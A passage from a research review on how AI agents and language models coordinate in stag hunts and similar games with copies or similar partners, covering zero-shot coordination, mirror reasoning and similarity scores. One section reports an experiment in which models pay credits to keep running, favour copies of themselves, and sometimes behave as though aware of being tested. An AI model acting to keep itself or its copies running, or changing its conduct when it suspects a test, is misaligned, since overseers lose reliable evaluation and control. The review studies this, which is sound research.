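which means that *s* is above about 36%. The hunter's own prompt is some evidence about *s*, but it is only one example of the prompts in use.

### What counts as the same act

An agent's prediction that its copy "will do the same" is also ambiguous when their payoffs differ, because it could mean the same action or the same decision rule. Suppose a shared stag is worth 5 to A but only 4 to B, and hare is worth 3 to each. A breaks even on hunting stag if B has a 3/5 chance of hunting it too, while B breaks even if A has a 3/4 chance. If each is 70% confident that the other will hunt stag, A expects 3.5 from stag and hunts it, while B expects 2.8 and hunts hare. Both chose the action with the higher expected payoff, but A gets nothing because it hunted stag alone.

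A's choice in its own position is therefore weak evidence about B's choice. To predict B's choice, A needs to consider what it would do with B's payoffs and information. The rule "do your part in the outcome that is best for both of us" would lead both copies to hunt stag, because they still prefer the same outcome. If each preferred a different joint project, this rule would not select one, and the copies would fail to coordinate if both insisted on their favourite or both gave way.

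Some roles have no actions in common. In the cat and dog game, Alice's choice to turn on the light and Bob's choice to say "cat" fit together only if both use the same code. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean "cat", so it coordinated well with itself.

Other models had no such consistent code. When Hayler and colleagues told the models that an identical instance was playing the other role, GPT-5.2, as Alice, took the safe action of removing the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the remaining cases it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information and the two had no reliable way to coordinate.

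### When only one copy knows who the other is

Copies with different prompts may also know different things about each other. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can take this into account. Two instances of the same model were given different professions and asked to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words were "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle", and the best choice depended on what each instance knew about the other.

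- If both know each other's profession, "stitches" stands out because it relates to both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's profession, the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. The tailor should therefore choose "scalpel", and the surgeon should expect this.
- If neither knows, a word linked to either profession would rely on information that the other lacks. "Bicycle" is the only word linked to neither.

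The prompts told both players what each of them knew. The researchers used ten pairs of professions and three kinds of prompt, which asked for an immediate answer, step-by-step reasoning, or reasoning about what the other player knew and would do. Each of 14 models played 90 games. The table shows how often pairs of players chose the intended word.

| Who knows the other's profession | Most models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
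|---|---|---|
| Both | Less than 50% | Near 100% |
| Only one | About 20–30% | Near 100% |
| Neither | 10–30% when asked to reason about the other player, otherwise almost never | Struggled unless asked to reason about the other player |

Players choosing at random would both pick the intended word about 6% of the time. When only one player knew the other's profession, mistakes usually came from that player choosing the word for its own profession or the shared word. When neither knew, at least one player usually chose the word for its own profession. The bold copy makes the same kind of mistake when it assumes its partner is also bold.

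These success rates probably understate what current models can do. Most of the 14 models were small, with 1 to 31 billion parameters, and the strongest did far better than the rest. A pair could also win by matching on an unintended word, which Rocca and colleagues counted separately as accidental. But the results show that sharing weights does not ensure that each copy will correctly work out what the other knows.

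### Agents from separate training runs

Two agents can also differ because they come from separate runs of the same training method. Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents separately so that they can cooperate when they first meet, with no chance to practise or communicate.

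*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players earn a reward only if they pull the same one of ten levers. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine, but which one depends on chance during training. Two agents from separate runs therefore match only one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11.

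Hu and colleagues' solution, other-play, trains each agent with a partner whose actions have been randomly relabelled in ways that leave the game unchanged. It maximises

*J*ₒₚ(*π*) = E[*J*(*π*¹, *φ*(*π*²))]

where *π*¹ and *π*² are the players' strategies, *J* is their expected reward, *φ* is a random relabelling and E averages over the relabellings. Relabelling can swap any of the nine levers that pay 1, so choosing one of them is worth only 1/9. It can't swap the tenth lever with any other, so that lever is still worth 0.9. Agents from separate runs all learn to pull it.

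The same problem arises in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. One pair failed to coordinate because a hint that meant "discard your first card" to one agent meant "play your second card" to the other. Adding other-play, which relabelled the card colours, raised the average with agents from other runs to 15.32.

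Other-play can still produce incompatible agents. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two levers and two rounds, where players gain 1 each time they match and lose 1 each time they don't. The players guess in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either rule earns 0.5 on average if both players use it and guess again after a mismatch. If one repeats and the other switches, they average −0.5. Other-play rates the two rules equally, so separate training runs may learn different ones.

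Treutlein and colleagues prove that a shared rule for breaking such ties solves the problem as they define it. But they consider this unsatisfactory, because zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid agreeing on an arbitrary rule in advance.

### Why the stag hunt is easier, and how it can still go wrong

The stag hunt has no such tie, because relabelling cannot swap two actions with different payoffs. If a developer rewards agents for their combined payoff, hunting stag together earns 10, hunting hare together earns 6 and hunting different animals earns 3. Every training run that finds the best strategy will therefore produce agents that hunt stag, so agents from different runs will be compatible.

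However, if each agent learns only from its own payoff, it is also stable for both to hunt hare. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) extends other-play to games where players have separate payoffs, but other-play's random relabelling cannot help agents choose between two actions it never swaps.

Separate runs may then agree on the worse action. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) reports experiments with a stag hunt on an eight-by-eight grid, where agents could hunt together or forage safely alone. Pairs that learned from their own rewards did not settle on hunting together in any run. When training also included examples of successful hunters' behaviour, agents often learned to hunt.

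Language models respond to words as well as payoffs. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that pairing models from the same family improves coordination on an obvious common choice. But different models may disagree about which feature makes a choice obvious. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, one lever paid slightly more than the others, and a big red arrow pointed to a different one. When the researchers asked models to write programs to play the game, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs. In a stag hunt, a prompt that called hare the "recommended" option could divide models in the same way.

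Newer models are much better at writing compatible programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had models write programs in independent sessions for Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. The models could test and revise each program only by having it play with a copy of itself. In one kitchen, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 with their training partners and −81 with agents from other runs. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with copies of themselves and 172 with programs from its other sessions. Programs by different models were also compatible. However, the researchers asked for programs that would work well with independently written partners, and both players shared one reward, so neither could choose a safe payoff for itself as a player can in a stag hunt.

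Developers can also give their agents a common principle. Hayler and colleagues wrote one that tells agents not to rely on arbitrary conventions, and it led models to remove the wall consistently in the cat and dog game. An automated search produced a shorter principle, telling agents to avoid actions that are good only if the partner infers one particular unstated reason. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that such principles can make agents too cautious. In a stag hunt, an agent might take the shorter one as a reason to hunt hare, since hunting stag succeeds only if the partner also sees a reason to choose it. A principle meant to produce stag would need to tell agents to do their part in the best common outcome.

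## Whether language models act differently when told that their partner is a copy

A developer could also tell an agent that its partner runs the same model. An agent that uses mirror reasoning might then hunt stag when it would otherwise have hunted hare. If it already hunts stag most of the time, this information can't make it do so much more often.

### How often models hunt stag without this information

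*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of a simple game. 317 of them are stag hunts. Each story describes the choice and its possible outcomes in words, from one player's point of view. The same model decides for both players, but the stories do not mention this.

Cobben and colleagues measured how often a model reached the best outcome for the pair, which in a stag hunt means that both hunt stag. The average across 15 models was 57%, but the models differed widely. The table shows results for nine of them, alongside their results in prisoner's dilemma stories.

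| Model | Best outcome in stag hunts | Best outcome in prisoner's dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 2% |

The paper's formula counts joint outcomes, but the caption to its results refers to actions. Under either interpretation, each model hunted stag at least as often as the table shows.

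How a model plays the prisoner's dilemma only roughly predicts how it plays a stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash usually defected in the prisoner's dilemma and usually hunted stag in the stag hunt, as would a player that only chooses its best reply and expects its partner to hunt stag. Claude Opus 4.5 almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is dominated, but hunted stag less reliably.

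The stories also affect the results. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time on average. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways of sustaining cooperation, likewise found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played once. Stag rates measured with stories may therefore not hold when models see only the payoffs.

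Learning that their partner is a copy could greatly change how the models near the bottom of the table act, but not necessarily for the better. Suppose a model knows that it hunts stag 20% of the time. If it learns that its partner is a copy and uses its own record to predict what the copy will do, it should value stag at 1 and hunt hare. The information favours stag only if the model expects the copy to follow the same reasoning it is following now.

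### Playing one's own model without knowing it

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest recent survey of models playing games, but it does not give a usable stag rate. It tested 25 models on 38 games, including two stag hunts played for ten rounds. In the first, two stag hunters got 4 each, two hare hunters got 2 each, a lone hare hunter got 3 and a lone stag hunter got 0. In the second, these payoffs were 5, 3, 4 and 0. The break-even probabilities of the partner choosing stag were 2/3 and 3/4, so stag was riskier in both games than under the standard payoffs.

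Affonso reports that every model had a coordination rate between 0.62 and 0.85, where the rate is the share of rounds, pooled over six games, in which the players made matching choices. This narrow range does not show that the models hunted stag equally often, because two agents that always hunted hare would score 1 in a stag hunt. One of the six games is also a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by differing.

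Affonso also compared how 16 mostly smaller models played against themselves and against other models in cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma, but not in stag hunts. Most cooperated with other models about as often as with themselves, or less often. Nine other, more advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against fixed strategies, so they can't be compared this way.

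A model can cooperate more with a copy of itself than with other models without recognising that its partner is a copy. Affonso's prompts described the partner only as another player, but the models could see what had happened in earlier rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 69% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5% of the time after its partner had defected. Two players that respond this way can keep cooperating with each other, but either would soon stop if paired with a partner that usually defects.

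Cobben and colleagues' models chose only once, so they had no earlier rounds to respond to. Pairing different models still lowered the average score by 6 percentage points across all the games. The models weren't told who their partner was, so this gap comes from differences in how they tend to choose. To test whether models act differently because their partner is a copy, researchers have to change only what they tell the models about the partner.

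### A small effect in matching games

Ballestero and colleagues did this with their 12 open questions, rewarding models either for matching another player's answer or for differing from it. They had originally told the models that the other player was "another LLM". In two new versions of the prompts, they told them that it was an identical copy or "another person". They then measured how the agreement rate between copies of each model changed, averaging over 16 models.

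| What the prompt said | Change when matching was rewarded | Change when differing was rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | +1.7 points | −2.0 points |
| Another person | +0.9 points (not statistically significant) | +1.2 points |

News of a copy helped in both games, but only slightly compared with the original agreement rates of 72% and 27%.

Knowing that they faced a copy changed the models' written reasoning much more than their results, although the strategies they described were sensible. In the matching game, they wrote less about what the other player would find natural and more about which answer was uniquely obvious. In the game that rewarded differing, they wrote more about choosing at random.

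The effect in the matching game may have been small because the models already had a good plan. A model that gives the most obvious answer to "another LLM" should usually give the same answer to a copy. The original prompts also already said that the partner was a language model, so the experiment measured only the added effect of calling it an "identical copy".

The effect could be larger in a stag hunt than in the matching game, because a stag hunt has a safe action, hunting hare, and a small change in confidence can reverse the choice between hare and stag. The matching game has no safe action. If being told that its partner is a copy raised a model's confidence that the partner would hunt stag from 58% to 62%, the better action would change from hare to stag.

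### A copy or a stranger who chooses alike

A model might treat a copy differently from a stranger because the copy is the same model, or because it is likely to make the same choice. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) tested these two explanations separately in controlled experiments, as part of a study of seven frontier models and over 200,000 decisions. When the partner's choices were correlated with the model's own, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. The paper concludes that models which seem to favour themselves are actually responding to this correlation.

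An agent that follows evidential decision theory would behave the same way, because its calculation depends on how its partner's choice correlates with its own, not on whether the partner is the same model.

Other processes could also produce this pattern. A model told that its partner will choose the same way might infer that the researchers want it to cooperate. The finding also concerns cooperation in game-theoretic scenarios generally, not stag hunts specifically.

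Developers may not be able to bring out this reasoning just by asking for it. Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. Kundu and colleagues instead give models graded scores for their similarity to their partner.

### Naming the partner in a repeated game

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether a model changes its behaviour when it is told that it is playing against itself. They used a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. They then multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the players.

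With two players, each point contributed gives both players 0.8 points. If both contribute everything, they get 16 each, and if both contribute nothing, they keep 10 each. If one contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor gets 8 and the other gets 18. A single round is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with more than two levels of cooperation, not a stag hunt.

GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3. In half of the games, the researchers told each model that its opponent was "another AI agent". In the other half, they falsely gave the model's own name as its opponent's. They also told each model to pursue the common good, told it to pursue its own payoff, or gave it only the rules. They ran 100 games for each combination of instructions and each description of the opponent.

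In the initial experiment, the prompts repeated the opponent's name every round and asked for reasoning before each choice. The table covers games in which both players had the same instructions, and shows how much a model's average contribution changed when its opponent had the same name as the model.

| Instructions to both players | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
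| Pursue the common good | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Rules only | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Pursue your own payoff | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

One passage in the paper describes contributions falling when both players pursued their own payoff, but the paper's figures and summary indicate that contributions rose.

Mirror reasoning could explain that rise. A player trying to maximize its own points should contribute if it expects its opponent to match it, because it would then get 16 points instead of 10. But this does not explain why models pursuing the common good gave less to an opponent with their own name. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of defection.

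Every model except Llama 4 Maverick already showed a gap of two or three points in the first round. The models had not yet seen how their opponent behaved, so the description of the opponent must have caused the gap.

However, the effect depended heavily on the prompt. Long and Teplica repeated the experiment with reworded instructions, no reminders and no request for reasoning. The average change was at most 1.3 points for any model and combination of instructions, compared with 4.2 points before. Some of the original effect may have come from the reminders. Claude Sonnet 4's output occasionally mentioned them, and in one game it included a count of seven reminders and described them as emphasising competition.

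In another experiment, the models played with actual copies of themselves, unlike in the games above. Four copies of one model, all with the same instructions, played 50 games under each condition. When instructed to pursue the common good, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 now contributed up to 2.5 points more if they were told that their partners were copies. Llama 4 Maverick also contributed more in this case, but it contributed less when instructed to pursue its own payoff. The changes for GPT-4o were not statistically significant.

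The name raised contributions in some games and lowered them in others. The experiment with real copies also used more players and different wording than the first experiment, so the reversal for Claude Sonnet 4 could have several causes. Across all three experiments, a substantial share of the comparisons showed no statistically significant change, and newer models have since replaced the four tested.

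### Three reasons to cooperate with a copy

If a model hunts stag more often when its partner is a copy, it might expect the copy to choose as it does, value the copy's success for its own sake, or share the copy's goals and want both of them to have resources to pursue them. Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that motives like these can produce the same behaviour in one setting and different behaviour in another.

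The standard stag hunt can distinguish these motives. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that its copy will hunt stag. If it cares only about its own payoff and does not use mirror reasoning, its expected payoff is 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so it would hunt hare. If it counts the copy's payoff equally with its own, the expected total is 5.8 from stag and 4.8 from hare, so it would hunt stag. The table shows what an agent with each motive alone would do.

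| Situation | Expects a like choice | Values the copy's success | Shares the copy's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy faces the same choice | Stag | Stag | Stag |
| A random draw makes the copy hunt stag 40% of the time | Hare | Stag | Stag |
| The same draw, and the copy's payoff serves a purpose the agent does not share | Hare | Stag | Hare |

The top row is an ordinary stag hunt between copies, where the motive can't be inferred from the choice. The random draw removes any reason to expect matching choices, and changing what the copy's payoff is for distinguishes the other two motives.

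In Perrault and Wilder's own experiment, a model earns credits by completing tasks and must pay 10 credits a round to keep running. It chooses between packages that assign credits or tasks to itself and to another model. The experiment includes no stag hunts or simultaneous choices. In the baseline condition, the other model does not face this choice and never learns what the chooser decided, so mirror reasoning gives the chooser no direct reason to be generous.

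The prompts described the other model in different ways. It could be the chooser's "continuation" or "fork", or have the same or different weights and conversation history. It could also have different weights but similar goals or abilities, or a habit of spending spare credits on video games. The "continuation" and "fork" prompts were otherwise identical, and in both, the other model had a copy of the chooser's entire history.

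In two further conditions, the researchers changed the reasons for being generous. In one, future partners could see the chooser's past decisions, so generosity could earn it a good reputation. In the other, the researchers told the chooser that the evaluation would run many times and that success meant a high average number of credits for a model. If copies all choose alike, each should gain over many runs by giving up one credit whenever this gives another copy two.

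| Model | Baseline | Decisions are public | Credits averaged over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Values credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as much as its own, and credits for others less | Gives others more credits and more of the tasks they prefer | Becomes much less generous |
| GLM 5.3 | Gives some weight to keeping any partner running | Gives more to models less like itself | Becomes less generous to all partners |
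| Claude Fable 5.1 | Values credits for nearly all partners as much as its own | Changes little | Values credits for its copies more than credits for other models |

GPT-5.6 Sol was often willing to shut down so that a partner described as its "continuation" could receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never when the partner was described as a "fork". Since only that word differed, Perrault and Wilder infer that the model valued the partner's success more when the description made the partner seem closer. Shared goals also appear to matter, because the model valued credits for a partner with different weights but similar goals as highly as credits for itself.

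They find no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM 5.3 cooperated because they expected copies to choose alike, since both became less generous when that expectation should have made generosity more useful. Claude Fable 5.1 is the only one of the three whose behaviour fits this explanation, but it may instead have interpreted the measure of success as covering all its copies. Fable was also so generous to nearly every partner in the baseline condition that being told its partner was a copy could make it only slightly more generous.

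Perrault and Wilder's result differs from Za and colleagues' finding that identity matters only through correlation. The difference may come from the tasks, because the other model in Perrault and Wilder's baseline makes no comparable choice, so the chooser's decision has nothing to correlate with. A model could rely on correlation when predicting a partner and still favour its "continuation" when dividing credits.

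The models' explanations do not reliably show which motive drives their choices. Several changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour hardly appeared in the summaries of its reasoning, while Ballestero and colleagues found large changes in reasoning but small changes in results. A model may therefore write about its copy's likely choice without acting on it, or treat the copy differently without mentioning it.

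Some of the models' behaviour may also have been a response to being tested. GLM 5.3 referred to a test or simulation in 19% of a sample of baseline responses, and in 46% when the prompt said it was being evaluated. Perrault and Wilder warn that changing how a task is described can dramatically change what current models do. They present their results mainly to demonstrate a method for studying future models, which they expect to have more stable dispositions.

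## Agents that are told, or work out, how similar they are

Most pairs of deployed agents are partly similar, so telling an agent only whether its partner is an exact copy leaves out most cases. An agent could instead receive a score for how similar the two are, or estimate it from the partner's past behaviour, and then hunt stag only with partners that are similar enough.

### Policies that respond to a difference score

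In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse this kind of rule from the point of view of the people who deploy the agents, whom they call principals. Their game has four steps.

1. Each principal submits a policy, which is a rule for turning a number into an action.
2. A mediator, or some other trusted process, works out how different the two policies are.
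3. Each policy receives this number, possibly with a random error.
4. Each policy acts, and the principals receive the payoffs.

This takes far less openness than letting each agent read the other's code. The simplest policy has a cutoff *θ*. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates if the reported difference is at most *θ* and defects otherwise. In one example, the two policies' reported difference is

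|*θ*₁ − *θ*₂| + *Z*

where *Z* is an error between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, drawn separately for each player. If the cutoffs are 1/2 and 3/4, the true difference is 1/4. The first policy then cooperates only when its error is at most 1/4, which happens 25% of the time, and the second cooperates 50% of the time.

If both principals choose a cutoff of 1, both agents always cooperate, and this is a Nash equilibrium. If one principal lowers its cutoff to 0.9 to exploit the other, its own agent defects 20% of the time, but the other agent also defects 10% of the time because the policies differ by 0.1. In the comparison prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 when the other player defects. The principal therefore gains 0.2 and loses 0.2, which leaves its payoff unchanged. If a player lost more than 2 when the other defected, lowering the cutoff would reduce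 the principal's payoff.

A causal decision theorist can accept this argument, because a principal who submits a different policy changes the reported difference, which causes the other agent to act differently. The argument does not require anyone to treat a choice as evidence of something it does not affect.

The main theorem is that for any pair of strategies that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs, some measure of difference makes the pair an equilibrium. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can secure when the other player tries to minimize that payoff. In the proof by Oesterheld and colleagues, each policy plays its part in the pair if the difference is below 1/2 and otherwise holds the other player to its minimax payoff. The measure returns 0 if both principals submit these exact policies and 1 otherwise, so a principal who deviates cannot gain.

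That measure is contrived, and it can support lopsided outcomes in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. A second theorem shows that such outcomes cannot be the best equilibria under more natural measures. Under these measures, for example, no policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy of it does. The theorem applies only to symmetric games in which payoffs are the sum of a separate contribution from each player, so it does not cover the stag hunt.

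### Can agents learn such a policy?

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn a cooperative equilibrium through training. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating is a complicated skill. Each network had to produce a mathematical function, and the closer this was to a target function for cooperation, the more it helped the other player. Each player scored −1 if both cooperated fully and −5 if both defected fully. Each network in turn adjusted its policy to do better against the other's current policy.

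In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks ended close to mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating with similar partners is worthwhile only if the partner has a similar rule, so neither network would have gained by starting to do so alone.

The researchers then added a first stage that trained each network separately to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated policies. After this stage, 26 of 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77. Cooperation was nearly complete at the start of paired training but declined quickly as the networks trained against each other. The researchers warn that learning to tell copies from random policies may not prepare a network for a partner that has trained to defect.

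The experiments did not include a stag hunt, but the first stage would suit one. An agent does best by hunting stag with a copy that will match its choice, but hare with a random partner that hunts stag half the time.

### A cutoff rule for the stag hunt

The equivalent policy in the stag hunt is to hunt stag if the reported difference is at most *θ*, and hare otherwise. With the same measure and errors as before, two agents with the same cutoff *θ* between 0 and 1 each hunt stag with probability *θ*. The table assumes that principals can submit only policies of this form.

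| Shared cutoff | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Equilibrium? | Payoff in the stag hunt | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | Yes | 2.55 | No |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | Yes | 3.8 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 5 | Yes |

Even a low shared cutoff improves on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt a shared cutoff between 0 and 0.6 is worse than always hunting hare, because the agents too often hunt stag alone.

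The main theorem gives a similar result for the stag hunt. A hunter can always secure 3 by hunting hare, so a pair of strategies qualifies only if it gives each hunter at least 3. This means that either both always hunt hare or both hunt stag at least 60% of the time. None of these outcomes is better than both always hunting stag, which is an equilibrium even without the score. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the score is what makes cooperation possible.

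In a stag hunt, the score helps you avoid hunting stag with partners who will hunt hare. Suppose that a share *c* of the agents you might meet use the same cutoff rule as you, and the rest always hunt hare. If you hunted stag with everyone, you would average 5*c*, which is better than the 3 you would get from always hunting hare only if *c* is above 60%. If the score always distinguishes the two groups, you hunt stag with the first and hare with the second, for an average of 3 + 2*c*. This is more than 3 however small the first group is.

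An unreliable score still helps. Suppose each agent recognises a fellow user of the rule 90% of the time and mistakes a hare hunter for a fellow user 10% of the time. Two users of the rule then average 4.35 each, and a user who meets a hare hunter averages 2.7. The rule is better than always hunting hare if *c* is above about 18%. A few agents could therefore start hunting stag in a population that mostly hunts hare, whereas they would do worse than by hunting hare if they had to trust everyone.

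### Giving language models a score

Language models have no preset cutoff, so researchers have to test how they respond to different similarity scores. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They told each model to maximise its own points and said that its partner saw the same score. Each model returned a probability for each action, and the researchers averaged ten responses per score.

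When the prompt said only that the two agents were "X% similar", some models took this as a correlation between their answers, some as the chance that both were drawing from the same distribution, and others as an unspecified likeness. After several rewrites, the final prompt said that the score measured how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem.

In the comparison prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They completed the change somewhere between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B switched abruptly, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 changed over several scores. Qwen 3.5 27B was the sixth. The other three behaved differently:

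- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Even at 100%, it reasoned that defecting was better whatever the other player did.
- GPT-4o, the oldest model, mixed the two actions at every score and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, with a rate of 70%, and then fell back to zero at higher scores.

Claude's reasoning suggests why. In one response at 80%, it calculated an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, which assumes that a partner that doesn't match will do the opposite. In another response, at 100%, it reasoned that an identical partner would also notice that defecting is dominant, so both would defect. Claude used mirror reasoning both times, expecting the partner to make the same choice in the first response and to follow the same argument for defecting in the second.

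The models that responded to the similarity score seem to have calculated their expected payoffs. If a mismatched partner defects, cooperating should become worthwhile at a score of 50%, and Gemini switched to cooperating at exactly that point when it reasoned at length. Kundu and colleagues then made a partner's cooperation more valuable, raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 or 10. This lowers the predicted threshold to 20% or 10%. In these games, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always once the score reached 10% to 30%. Another model classified the reasons given in the responses. It found superrational arguments in up to 96% of responses at high scores, and little concern for total welfare.

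The prompt's wording also mattered. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable.

### How the score affects stag hunting

Kundu and colleagues ran the stag hunt, with the standard payoffs, on five of the nine models. Stag rates were already high without a similarity score, so high scores could raise them only a little. The main effect was that low scores made models less likely to hunt stag.

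| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gradual rise to full cooperation | Stag rate never falls as the score rises |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Abrupt switch to full cooperation | Stag rate never falls as the score rises |
| Gemma 4 31B | Abrupt switch to full cooperation | Stag rate never falls as the score rises |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peak of 70% at a score of 80% | Below a score of 80%, hunts stag less than without a score, but always at least half the time |
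| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defects | Stag rate goes up and down as the score rises |

Kundu and colleagues could not find a game-theoretic explanation for GPT-5.4 mini's pattern. With ten responses per score, a rate near 50% can have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so chance may account for some of it. Still, a model that reasons causally can use the score in the stag hunt, because its best reply depends on what it predicts the other player will do, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma its best reply is the same for any prediction.

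The predicted threshold of 3/5 is hard to test here because it applies only to agents that would otherwise hunt hare, and these models mostly hunted stag even when they weren't given a score. A model that treats the score as the chance of a match also has to assume something about a partner that doesn't match.

| If the partner doesn't match, it | Best choice |
|---|---|
| hunts hare | Stag above 60%, hare below |
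| does the opposite | Stag above 60%, hare below |
| acts as it would without a score, hunting stag more than 60% of the time | Stag at every score |

The drop at low scores suggests that models sometimes made one of the first two assumptions. But a model that always made one of them would never hunt stag at a score of 0%, and Claude still did at least half the time. If two copies each hunted stag with probability 1/2, they would average 2.75, less than the 3 they would get by always hunting hare.

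A better test of the threshold would use a game in which models hunt hare when they have no score. It should also include stronger models, since Kundu and colleagues chose most of theirs partly to limit costs.

### Scores that contain no information

In deployment, a similarity score would have to come from some kind of measurement. Kundu and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with five models, this time naming the test that had supposedly produced the score. The tests included expert-level exam questions, moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire and problems in decision theory. Two were controls, in which an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent and the score was how often the results matched. The researchers told the models that the agents' own answers had no effect on these sequences, and asked them to think hard about how relevant the test was.

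The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the scores came from coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random scores as noise, but when the score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. GPT-5.4 mini was unaffected by any score, random or not. Kundu and colleagues point out that people may make a similar mistake, since they are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

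Acting on a random score is an error in the prisoner's dilemma, but it may not be in the stag hunt. If an agent knows that its partner hunts stag whenever both of them see a high number, a high number is a good reason to hunt stag, even if it came from dice. The number then works like a traffic light, which coordinates drivers without giving them any information about each other. This works only if both agents see the same number and respond to it in the same way. If one agent acts on the number, like Gemini, while the other recognises that it is noise and hunts hare, the first gets nothing.

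### Measured similarity and models' own judgement

The researchers also obtained real similarity scores in two ways. The first was a formula, usually the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer. For the second, they showed a model its partner's answers and explanations, but not its own answers, and asked it to judge how similar the two models were. Pairs of models then played the prisoner's dilemma knowing only the score. The table gives their average payoffs, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation.

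| Source of the score | Formula | Model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questionnaire | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The two methods differed most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The models often gave different answers, so the formula produced low similarity scores and nearly all of them defected. But when the models judged for themselves, they rated each other as highly similar and often cooperated. Their ratings fell when they saw the partner's answers without its explanations, plausibly because models explain themselves in similar ways even when they reach different conclusions.

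In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde describes this as a tendency to overestimate similarity. The formula isn't necessarily the better guide, because two models may disagree about difficult mathematics and still choose the same action in a stag hunt. Neither method measures how often the partner hunts stag when the agent does.

Despite these flaws, the scores raised payoffs. With the best formula score, agents achieved about 72% of the gain from cooperating. In Tewolde's comparison of other arrangements, which used slightly different models, agents achieved 80% when they could sign binding contracts and 70% when they could delegate to a mediator.

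### Agents that are unsure of their own algorithm

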